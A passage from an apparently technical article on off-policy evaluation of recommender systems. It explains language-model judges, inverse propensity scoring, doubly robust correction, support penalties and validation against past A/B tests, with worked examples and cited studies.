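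The value of 0.87 probably overstates how well the language model would judge a new policy. The model predicted interest only in films that people had also labelled, and both rankings counted every other film as irrelevant. People had labelled between 7% and 84% of the top 100 films, depending on the recommender. Recommenders with few labelled films would tend to score poorly in both rankings, however good the language model's predictions were. The comparison also used people's stated interest, not what they went on to watch.

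Penha and colleagues also used a language-model judge while developing a podcast recommender, and the figure of 0.87 doesn't apply there. They judged the top five recommendations for 100 users. The judge's rankings of different versions agreed poorly with rankings based on logged interactions. For two versions, they also asked 20 employees which recommendations they preferred:

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
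|---|---|---|
| Withheld interactions | 0.512 | 0.295 |
| Language-model judge | 0.734 | 0.890 |
| Employees' preference | 0.286 | 0.524 |

The employees and the language model both favoured version 2, which included a correction for popularity. If each employee made one comparison, a lead of this size could easily be due to chance. Penha and colleagues used the judge to help choose a version for live testing, but they don't report how that version did with users.

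A language-model judge has its own biases. Penha and colleagues point out that it may contain more information about popular items and that its training data may have included public test data. In their film experiment, they also gave the judge each film's average rating and number of ratings, which could bring back the popularity bias they hoped to avoid. If a team also uses the judge model to train the recommender, the model is no longer a separate judge.

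A language model is most useful for finding cases to investigate. If it disagrees with the ensemble about a policy, the team can look at the recommendations that caused the disagreement. Agreement between the two is somewhat more credible than agreement between models trained on the same clicks, but the ensemble and the language model may still both favour well-known items.

### Training on logged rewards alone

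A team can also train a policy without querying a reward model, and keep any reward model it has as a separate judge. The exponential weighting method of Chidambaram and colleagues trains this way, and it improved NDCG@10 where PPO and DPO reduced it.

The drawback is slower improvement. Suppose the film service's log has 950 showings of the thriller with 95 clicks, as before, but the 50 showings of the comedy got 20 clicks. The comedy's click rate is now 40%, four times the thriller's, and the best policy would show it every time. With λ = 1, each click gets a weight of 2.7 and each showing without a click gets a weight of 1. The comedy then has 7% of the total weight, so a policy that imitates the weighted log shows it 7% of the time, up from 5%. Even with a tiny λ, which makes only the clicks count, the policy would show the comedy 17% of the time, because it got 20 of the 115 clicks.

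The documentary has no logged events to weight. A recommender that generalises from similar films might still suggest it occasionally, but training would not show whether users enjoy it. The method also copies any flaw in the label, such as credit for clickbait. The comedy's share can grow if the team deploys the new policy, logs more responses and trains again, but each round requires showing the policy to real users.

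## How can the judge's verdict be checked against real outcomes?

When a team deploys a policy, it can log how real users respond to the items the policy recommends. An evaluator can reweight those responses to estimate a new policy's value, or use them to correct the judge's score. The evaluator can also compare the judge's predictions with the results of past A/B tests.

### Reweighting the log

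Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) estimates a policy's value from logged rewards alone, without a reward model. An event's propensity is π0(a|x), the probability that the logging policy would show that item in that context. IPS gives each logged reward the weight w = π(a|x)/π0(a|x) and averages:

V̂_IPS(π) = (1/n) Σ_i w_i r_i

This works because the logging policy's probabilities cancel. In a given context, the average weighted reward is

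Σ_a π0(a|x) · [π(a|x)/π0(a|x)] · r(x,a) = Σ_a π(a|x) r(x,a)

The right-hand side is the target policy's expected reward in that context, so averaging over contexts gives V(π). The cancellation requires π0(a|x) > 0 for every item the target policy might show.

In the film service's log, the thriller got 95 clicks from 950 recommendations and the comedy got 2 from 50. The target policy shows each film half the time, so the weights are again 0.53 for the thriller and 10 for the comedy. The estimated click rate is (95 × 0.53 + 2 × 10)/1,000 = 0.07, which is correct if the logged click rates are the true ones. But one more click on the comedy would have raised the estimate to 0.08. Its standard error is about 0.015, compared with 0.008 for 1,000 live recommendations from the target policy.

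The weights average 1 over many logs, but not necessarily in any one log. If the logging policy happened to show the comedy 60 times and the thriller 940 times, the weights would total 1,095. If every user clicked, IPS would then estimate 1.095 clicks per recommendation. Self-normalised IPS (SNIPS) would estimate exactly 1, because it divides by the total weight instead of the number of recommendations. SNIPS has a small bias that shrinks as the log grows, but its variance is usually lower than that of IPS.

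### Where the weights fail

IPS needs the logging policy's probabilities, and many services don't record them. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* that the probability of showing a given result is hard to obtain because large search systems are so complex. *Session-Level Optimization* trains a separate model to estimate these probabilities for a music service. Errors in the probabilities cause errors in the score. If the film service's evaluator believed that the comedy's probability was 2.5% instead of 5%, the comedy clicks would count double and the estimate would be 0.09 instead of 0.07.

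Many recommenders always show their top-ranked item, so every other item has a propensity of zero. Reweighting can't recover rewards that the log doesn't contain, and IPS in effect counts them as zero. A policy that always shows the documentary gets an IPS estimate of 0, however much users would like it. *Off-Policy Evaluation of Candidate Generators in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) therefore assumes that the service runs a second, randomised policy just to collect data, while most users get the normal one.

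Even when every propensity is above zero, a few weights can be very large. The usual remedy is to cap them, which reduces the variance but leaves out some of the target policy's reward. In *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018) looked for a suitable cap for one live test at the advertising company Criteo, where each recommendation is a ranked list of products. To detect a 1% improvement, they needed a cap below about 100 to keep the variance low enough, but a cap above 10^23 to guarantee that the bias was low enough.

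*StableDR* (2022) points out that extreme weights are common in recommenders because many users and items have few events. Weights become more extreme over a session because those of successive recommendations multiply. If each of ten recommendations has a weight of 2, the last reward has a weight of 1,024.

Extreme weights also make the usual confidence interval too narrow. If a log happens to contain none of the rare, heavily weighted events, the estimated variance is too low. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (Jeunen, Mandav et al., 2024) widens the interval when the effective sample size is low. On synthetic data, this reduced the number of events needed for reliable intervals by a factor of up to 60.

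### Correcting the judge's score

The doubly robust estimator starts with the direct method's score and uses logged rewards to correct it:

V̂_DR(π) = V̂_DM(π) + (1/n) Σ_i w_i [r_i − r̂(x_i,a_i)]

The term in square brackets is the residual, meaning how far the observed reward was from the prediction. The weights make the average residual match the target policy's choices, by the same cancellation as in IPS. The correction therefore has an expected value of

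E_x Σ_a π(a|x) [r(x,a) − r̂(x,a)]

This is the direct method's model error with the opposite sign, so adding it leaves V(π).

*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) explains that the result is unbiased if either the reward model or the propensities are accurate. If the reward model is right, the residuals average zero under any weights. If both are wrong, the bias for a single recommendation is the average of (1 − π0/π̂0)(r̂ − r) over the target policy's choices, where π̂0 is the estimated propensity. If the judge overrates an item by 0.10 and the evaluator puts its propensity at 5.5% when it is really 5%, the bias is 0.09 × 0.10 = 0.009, far less than the judge's own error.

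With an ensemble, r̂ can be the mean of the members' predictions. The correction should use events that no member trained on. Otherwise the members will have partly fitted the random variation in those rewards, and the residuals will be too small.

In the two-segment example, the judge predicts that 50% of users in segment B would finish item 3. Suppose the service keeps a separate exploration log of 1,000 visits from segment B, in which it showed item 3 at random on 5% of visits. Of those 50 users, 20 finished it. The new policy always shows item 3 in this segment, so each of these events has a weight of 1/0.05 = 20, and the other 950 have a weight of zero. The residual is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 for a user who finished and −0.50 for one who did not:

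(1/1,000) × 20 × [20 × 0.50 + 30 × (−0.50)] = −0.10

The corrected prediction is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40, with a standard error of about √(0.40 × 0.60/50) = 0.07. This lowers the new policy's score from 0.40 to 0.35, nearly level with the old policy's 0.36 instead of clearly ahead of it. Because segment B is half the audience, the standard error of the difference between the policies is about 0.035, even if the other three predictions are exact.

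The correction revealed an error that all five members shared and that their agreement had hidden. It also removes their disagreement about item 3. A member that predicted 0.30 would get a correction of +0.10, and one that predicted 0.70 would get −0.30, so both end up at 0.40. The spread between corrected members is therefore almost no help in judging how accurate 0.40 is, and the evaluator should use the standard error of the correction instead.

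The judge still helps because the residuals vary less than the rewards. In this example, IPS alone would have a standard error of 0.089. Gilotte and colleagues point out that this benefit nearly disappears when rewards are rare. If one recommendation in a thousand gets a click, even a perfect prediction of 0.001 leaves almost all of the variation unexplained. *From Weighting to Modeling* notes that the doubly robust estimator does not reduce the variance of the weights.

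The correction can also use several models without averaging them. *Multiple Robust Learning for Recommendation* (2022) describes an estimator that uses several models of the propensities and several models of the prediction errors. It can be unbiased under weaker conditions than the doubly robust estimator, which relies on one model of each kind. It was designed for training recommenders on biased ratings. It could still be biased if all the models made the same mistake.

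### How much exploration is enough

The new policy beats the old one if more than 42% of segment B would finish item 3. The closer the true rate is to that threshold, the more exploration is needed. If the true rate is 50%, as the judge predicts, it is two standard errors above the threshold when the standard error is 0.04, which takes about 150 showings, or 3,000 visits with item 3 shown on 5% of them. If the true rate is 40%, it is only two percentage points from the threshold, so the standard error has to be 0.01, which takes about 2,400 showings, or 48,000 visits.

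Random exploration becomes inefficient with a large catalogue. If the same 2,400 showings were spread over 1,000 items, each item would get two or three. But the correction requires only the average residual over the items that the target policy shows, not an accurate estimate for each item. If the target policy chooses the items shown in the exploration traffic, every weight is 1 and 2,400 showings are enough however many items the policy uses. This is in effect a small live test in which the judge's predictions reduce the noise. Random exploration requires more showings per policy, but the same log can be used to check later candidates.

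None of this repairs a bad label, so a log of clicks still gives credit for clickbait.

### Measuring support

The correction can only cover items that the log contains. Wang and colleagues at Amazon show that when a new policy recommends items that the logging policy never showed, the doubly robust estimator keeps the reward model's whole error on those items. If such items make up 30% of the policy's recommendations and the judge overrates them by 0.10, the score will be 0.03 too high, however large the log is.

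They reduce this bias by grouping each new item with similar items that users have already seen. The weights then use each group's total probability, so the observed items stand in for the new one, and the reward model only has to predict the difference between them. On synthetic and benchmark data, this method was less biased than the standard estimators. But if the film service grouped the documentary with the thriller, the result would depend on whether the judge correctly predicted the difference in how people respond to them.

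An evaluator should therefore check how much of the target policy's behaviour the log supports before trusting any corrected score. Effective sample size, a common check, can miss gaps in that support. For example, a policy might show the thriller half the time and the documentary half the time. In the film service's log, all 950 thriller events would have a weight of 0.53 and the comedy events a weight of zero. The effective sample size would be high, at 950 out of 1,000, even though the log has no data on the documentary, which makes up half of the policy's recommendations.

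The average weight does reveal the gap, because it should be close to 1 but is 0.5 here. Half of the target policy's probability falls on an item that the log lacks. SNIPS divides by the total weight, so the gap doesn't show in its estimate. The click rate it gives, 0.10, is correct only if users would click on the documentary as often as on the thriller. IPS gives 0.05, which is correct only if nobody would click on the documentary.

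Chapagain (2026), in *CASP*, includes support in the rule for choosing a policy. The method is for recommenders with two stages, in which a candidate generator picks a small set of items and a ranker chooses from that set. Changing the generator changes which items the ranker can show, so it can easily take a policy outside the log. CASP gives each policy its doubly robust estimate minus λ times a support burden, where λ is a constant that sets the strength of the penalty. With a single stage, the burden is

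B(π) = E_x Σ_a π(a|x)²/π0(a|x)

The burden is the average squared weight, and the variance of IPS is at most the burden times the square of the maximum reward, divided by n. The logging policy has a burden of 1. For the policy that splits its recommendations evenly between the thriller and the comedy, the burden is 0.25/0.95 + 0.25/0.05 = 5.3, so 1,000 events give an effective sample size of about 190. For a policy that shows the documentary, the burden is infinite because the logging policy never shows it.

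Chapagain first tested CASP in simulations, where the true value of every policy is known. The table shows averages over four sets of simulations, with different degrees of interaction between the stages, levels of support, catalogue sizes and sample sizes:

| How the evaluator chose the policy | True value | Support burden |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 0.712 | 45.0 |
| Doubly robust estimate | 0.718 | 31.3 |
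| Doubly robust estimate minus an uncertainty penalty | 0.718 | 31.0 |
| CASP | 0.715 | 26.8 |

Correcting the reward model led to slightly better policies. Adding the support penalty then reduced the burden by 14% and lowered true value by 0.003. In these simulations, the penalty made the estimates easier to trust but did not lead to better policies.

The second test used MovieLens 1M, with a rating of four stars or more as the reward. The dataset doesn't record what users were offered, so Chapagain invented a logging policy with four candidate generators and calculated its probabilities. Over 20 repetitions, choosing by the doubly robust estimate alone gave an average estimate of 0.888, but about 65% of the chosen policies' recommendations were outside the log. CASP chose policies with an average estimate of 0.831 and almost no recommendations outside the log. Effective sample size was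 misleading because it was higher for the policies chosen by the estimate alone (352) than for those CASP chose (213).

The burdens in this test were about 658 million and 40, but the gap is this large only because the method replaces a propensity of zero with one in a billion to avoid dividing by zero. A policy with 65% of its recommendations outside the log therefore gets a burden of about 650 million, and almost any positive penalty would be enough to rule it out.

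The penalty Chapagain used, λ = 0.05, also seems high for this dataset. A burden of 40 lowers a policy's score by 2 points when the maximum reward is 1, so differences in burden would outweigh most differences in estimated value. Chapagain suggests an alternative that is easier to interpret: set a limit on the burden and choose the policy with the highest estimated value within that limit. The true values of these policies are unknown, so the MovieLens test can't show whether CASP chose better ones.

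### When to give no verdict

An evaluator can calculate how much the unsupported recommendations could affect a policy's value. If the policy that splits its recommendations equally between the thriller and the documentary gets a click rate of 0.10 on the thriller, that half contributes 0.05. The documentary's click rate could be anything from 0 to 1, so the policy's value is between 0.05 and 0.55. The logging policy's value of 0.097 falls in this range, so the evaluator can't tell from the log which policy is better. Assuming no film gets a click rate above 0.20 narrows the range to between 0.05 and 0.15, which still includes 0.097.

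If the policy showed the documentary only 2% of the time, its value would be between 0.098 and 0.118. Apart from sampling error, it would then be at least as good as the logging policy even if nobody clicked on the documentary.

When the range extends both above and below the old policy's value, the evaluator should report that the data don't support a verdict. A score of 0.15 with a warning is worse than no score, because a team comparing dozens of candidates will probably sort them by score and ignore the warning. Without a verdict, the team can show the documentary to a few hundred random users, remove it from the policy, or run a live test. Sampling error can also prevent a verdict, even when support is complete. Gilotte and colleagues left uncapped weighting out of their comparison because its intervals were so wide that they would never have shown a winner.

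### Combining several estimates

IPS, SNIPS and the doubly robust estimator use the same log in different ways, so their errors are only partly correlated. *Meta Off-Policy Estimation*, published in August 2025, combines their estimates into a weighted average with the lowest possible variance. The weights are calculated from the estimates' variances and covariances. They add up to 1, so the average is unbiased if every estimate is.

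The combined estimate can fall outside the range of its inputs. Suppose one estimate is 0.040 with a standard error of 0.010, another is 0.050 with a standard error of 0.020, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. The best weights are 1.57 and −0.57, which give a combined estimate of 0.034 with a standard error of 0.007. The combined estimate is lower than both inputs because, when the noisier estimate is higher, both are probably too high. This adjustment depends on knowing the correlation accurately, and the evaluator has to estimate it from the same log.

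In his paper, Olivier Jeunen tested the method on the Open Bandit Dataset from the fashion retailer ZOZOTOWN. Users had seen three recommended products, chosen at random for one group and by a learning algorithm for another. He estimated the algorithm's click rate from the random group's data and compared it with the actual rate. For the men's clothing campaign, the combined estimate's confidence interval contained the true value and was 47% as wide as the narrowest input interval, which came from the doubly robust estimator. Narrowing that interval as much by collecting more data would take over four times as many events. The gains were smaller in the other campaigns. The test also relied on randomly logged data, which is the easiest case for all of these methods.

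The direct method's score should not be one of the inputs. In a simulation with 256 random seeds, including the score helped when the log was small or the target policy was very different from the logging policy. With about a million events, the score's small bias became larger than its standard error, and including the score made the combination worse.

In the two-segment example, the judge predicts a gain of 0.04 with a sampling error of 0.0014, while the corrected difference is −0.01 with a standard error of 0.035. If the method treats the two estimates as independent and unbiased, it gives the judge 99.8% of the weight and returns a gain of 0.04. The judge would still get 83% of the weight if the ensemble's spread of 0.016 were used as its standard error, because the spread leaves out the error that the members share.

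### Scoring past A/B tests

Many services have records of earlier A/B tests, which an evaluator can use to check whether the judge would have predicted the results. For each test, the evaluator needs the logs from before it began and working copies of both policies. They retrain every member of the ensemble on those logs, score both policies, and compare the predicted difference with the measured one.

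The cut-off date has to apply to everything the judge uses, including its item representations. Choosing settings by their results on these tests will make the judge look better than it is, so the team should set some tests aside until the end.

The evaluator should compare the judge's predictions with live test results on the sign, order and size of the effects, because a judge can get one right and another wrong. Suppose three new policies raised watch time by 1%, 2% and 3% in live tests, and the judge predicted 4%, 8% and 12%. The signs and order are correct, but each predicted gain is four times the measured one.

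A few tests provide little evidence of the judge's accuracy. If, in 16 of 20 tests, the judge correctly predicts whether the new policy is an improvement, a 95% interval for its long-run success rate runs from about 56% to 94%. And if 15 of the 20 new policies were improvements, predicting an improvement every time would have been right 15 times.

The tested policies are also not a random sample of candidates, because offline scores have usually eliminated most candidates before testing, as *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* notes. If the team eliminated good policies using a measure similar to the judge's, past tests can't show how many of them the judge would also have rejected.

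This selection can also lower the correlation between predicted and live effects. Suppose the correlation is 0.70 across all candidates and both quantities are normally distributed. If the team tests only the 10% with the highest predictions, the correlation among those tested is about 0.37. A fairly good judge can therefore show a low correlation in past tests. The tested policies are also usually small changes to the production system, so accurate predictions for them are only weak evidence that the judge will be accurate on a policy trained to maximise its score.

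Live test results also contain errors. If the true effects vary as much as the measurement error in the tests, even perfect predictions would correlate at only 0.71 with the measured effects. Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, constructed a case in which a live test was worse than IPS at choosing between two similar policies. In 10,000 simulated trials, comparing the average rewards of the two test groups picked the worse policy 27.49% of the time, while IPS, using data from only one of the policies, picked it 9.05% of the time.

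IPS was less accurate for each policy separately. But it estimated both values from the same events, so its errors tended to go in the same direction and cancel when the policies were compared, while the two groups in an A/B test have independent errors. IPS probably had an easier task here than in production, because the researchers had built the logging policy themselves. Still, when the judge disagrees with a close A/B test, the A/B test may be wrong.

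### Published comparisons with live results

The most detailed comparison is by Gilotte and colleagues, who used 39 past A/B tests at Criteo with hundreds of billions of recommendations. For each test, they estimated the new policy's effect on clicks from the old policy's log and compared it with the live effect. All four of their estimators capped the weights at 100 and differed in how they made up for the missing reward:

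| Treatment of the capped weights | Correlation with live effect | Predicted gains that were real | Real gains missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | −0.15 | 28% | 64% |
| Rescaled over the whole log | 0.24 | 47% | 33% |
| Rescaled within groups of similar contexts | 0.36 | 53% | 28% |
| Rescaled within each context | 0.49 | 56% | 16% |

Capping without an adjustment counts the missing reward as zero, so it underestimates every new policy. Gilotte and colleagues attribute the negative correlation to this underestimation, because clear gains outnumbered clear losses in their tests.

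Rescaling over the whole log assumes that the part removed by capping would have earned the same average reward as the rest. Gilotte and colleagues give an example where this fails. Registered customers are 10% of users, and a new policy raises their average reward from 10 to 12. The average for other users stays at 1, so the true overall average rises from 1.9 to 2.1. Because the new policy changes recommendations only for registered customers, capping removes 30% of their weight and leaves other users' weight unchanged. The rescaled estimate is 1.8, which is below the old average of 1.9, so the improvement looks like a loss. Rescaling within each context avoids this error.

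Even the best estimator explained only about a quarter of the variation in live effects, and 44% of the gains it predicted were not real. Gilotte and colleagues consider missing a real gain worse than predicting a false one, because a false prediction leads to one unnecessary test, while a good policy that is never tested is permanently lost. By that standard, the best estimator was useful for deciding what to test.

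None of the four estimators uses a reward model to predict responses to unseen items. The researchers left out the doubly robust estimator because it is too noisy without a cap and depends heavily on the reward model with one. The correlations are also uncertain because there were so few tests, with 80% ranges of 0.49 ± 0.13 for the best estimator and −0.15 ± 0.35 for the worst.

Comparisons that do involve reward models cover far fewer policies. At Tencent, Zhang and colleagues computed scores that ranked four policies in the same order as their live effects on time in the app, but not in the same order as their effects on positive interactions. Lahiri and colleagues ranked two nearly identical page layouts correctly, and Malmir and colleagues' weighted model picked the best of five advertising policies 40% of the time. A very good judge could have produced these results, but so could a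 mediocre one.

An offline measure that predicts one kind of user response well may predict another poorly. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) reports how well offline measures matched the results of past tests of ranking models. The measures predicted live changes in clicks very well, but they did poorly on how often users saved an item, the outcome Pinterest cared about most. The company therefore used them as a sanity check and a rough guide. *Recommender Systems* (2023), a primer on the field, describes the weak or missing correlation between offline and online comparisons as an open challenge.

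Researchers have compared other approaches with live tests. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Slate Recommendations with Sequential Reward Interactions* (2020) introduces a form of IPS for playlists and similar sequences, where the response to one item depends on the ones before it. This estimator predicted A/B results in a live system more accurately than earlier ones. *AlignUSER* (2026) uses language models to simulate users. Across 55 past tests on a food recommendation platform, the number of pages its simulated users visited tracked the live results better than the numbers from other simulators.

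No published study seems to have compared an ensemble of reward models' scores for recommendation policies with A/B results, so it is unknown whether agreement within the ensemble predicts success in live tests. A team with 30 or 40 past tests could check whether the judge predicts the sign of the effect correctly more often when its members agree, and how often the measured effect falls inside the ensemble's interval.

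Live tests that need less traffic would make this kind of study easier and let a team test some of the candidates that the judge rejects. Zhang and colleagues at Airbnb describe one such method, interleaving, which merges the results of two ranking policies into a single list. The policies take turns adding their next listing, and a coin flip decides which goes first. If both would add the same listing, neither gets credit for it. The policy whose listings lead to more bookings wins. Because each user compares both policies directly, the method needed about one-fiftieth of the traffic of an A/B test. However, it only shows which results users prefer when they see both, so it doesn't measure how much either policy would earn by itself.

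### Checking the method in a simulation

In a simulation, the researcher knows the true value of every policy and can measure the error of any estimate. Qiao, Malmir and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Off-Policy Evaluation of Ranking Models*, created 10,000 advertisements and used a fixed, randomly generated neural network to set each one's true conversion rate. At each step, the logging policy ranked five random advertisements and showed the top one. They trained new policies on the resulting log and estimated their values using the direct method, SNIPS and a self-normalised doubly robust estimator. They also tried each reward model with and without extra weight on the advertisements the new policy would show.

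The doubly robust estimator with the reweighted model had the lowest error. The paper's results section ranks SNIPS second, ahead of the direct method, but its conclusion ranks SNIPS last. The design makes large weights likely. If the logging policy ranks an advertisement above only 10% of the others, that advertisement beats four random competitors once in 10,000 times. If the new policy ranks it first, its weight is 10,000. The simulated users were also all identical, so the simulation leaves out errors that occur when a policy shows familiar items to a new audience.

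Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020), in *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, ran eleven recommenders in six simulated environments where recommendations affect users' later behaviour. Offline accuracy correlated with online performance, but with diminishing returns. The ranking of the recommenders also changed with the amount of data initially available, so a judge that ranks policies correctly on a large service may not do so on a small one.

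A simulation is well suited to testing an ensemble's weaknesses because the researcher can deliberately create an error that the members share. For example, the simulated logging policy could choose its audience using information that the reward models lack. The researcher could then measure how often the members agree on the wrong policy, and how much random exploration the doubly robust correction needs to detect the mistake. The results depend on how the simulated users behave. If the researcher fits the simulator to the same log as the judge, using a similar model, it may reproduce the judge's errors and make the judge look accurate.
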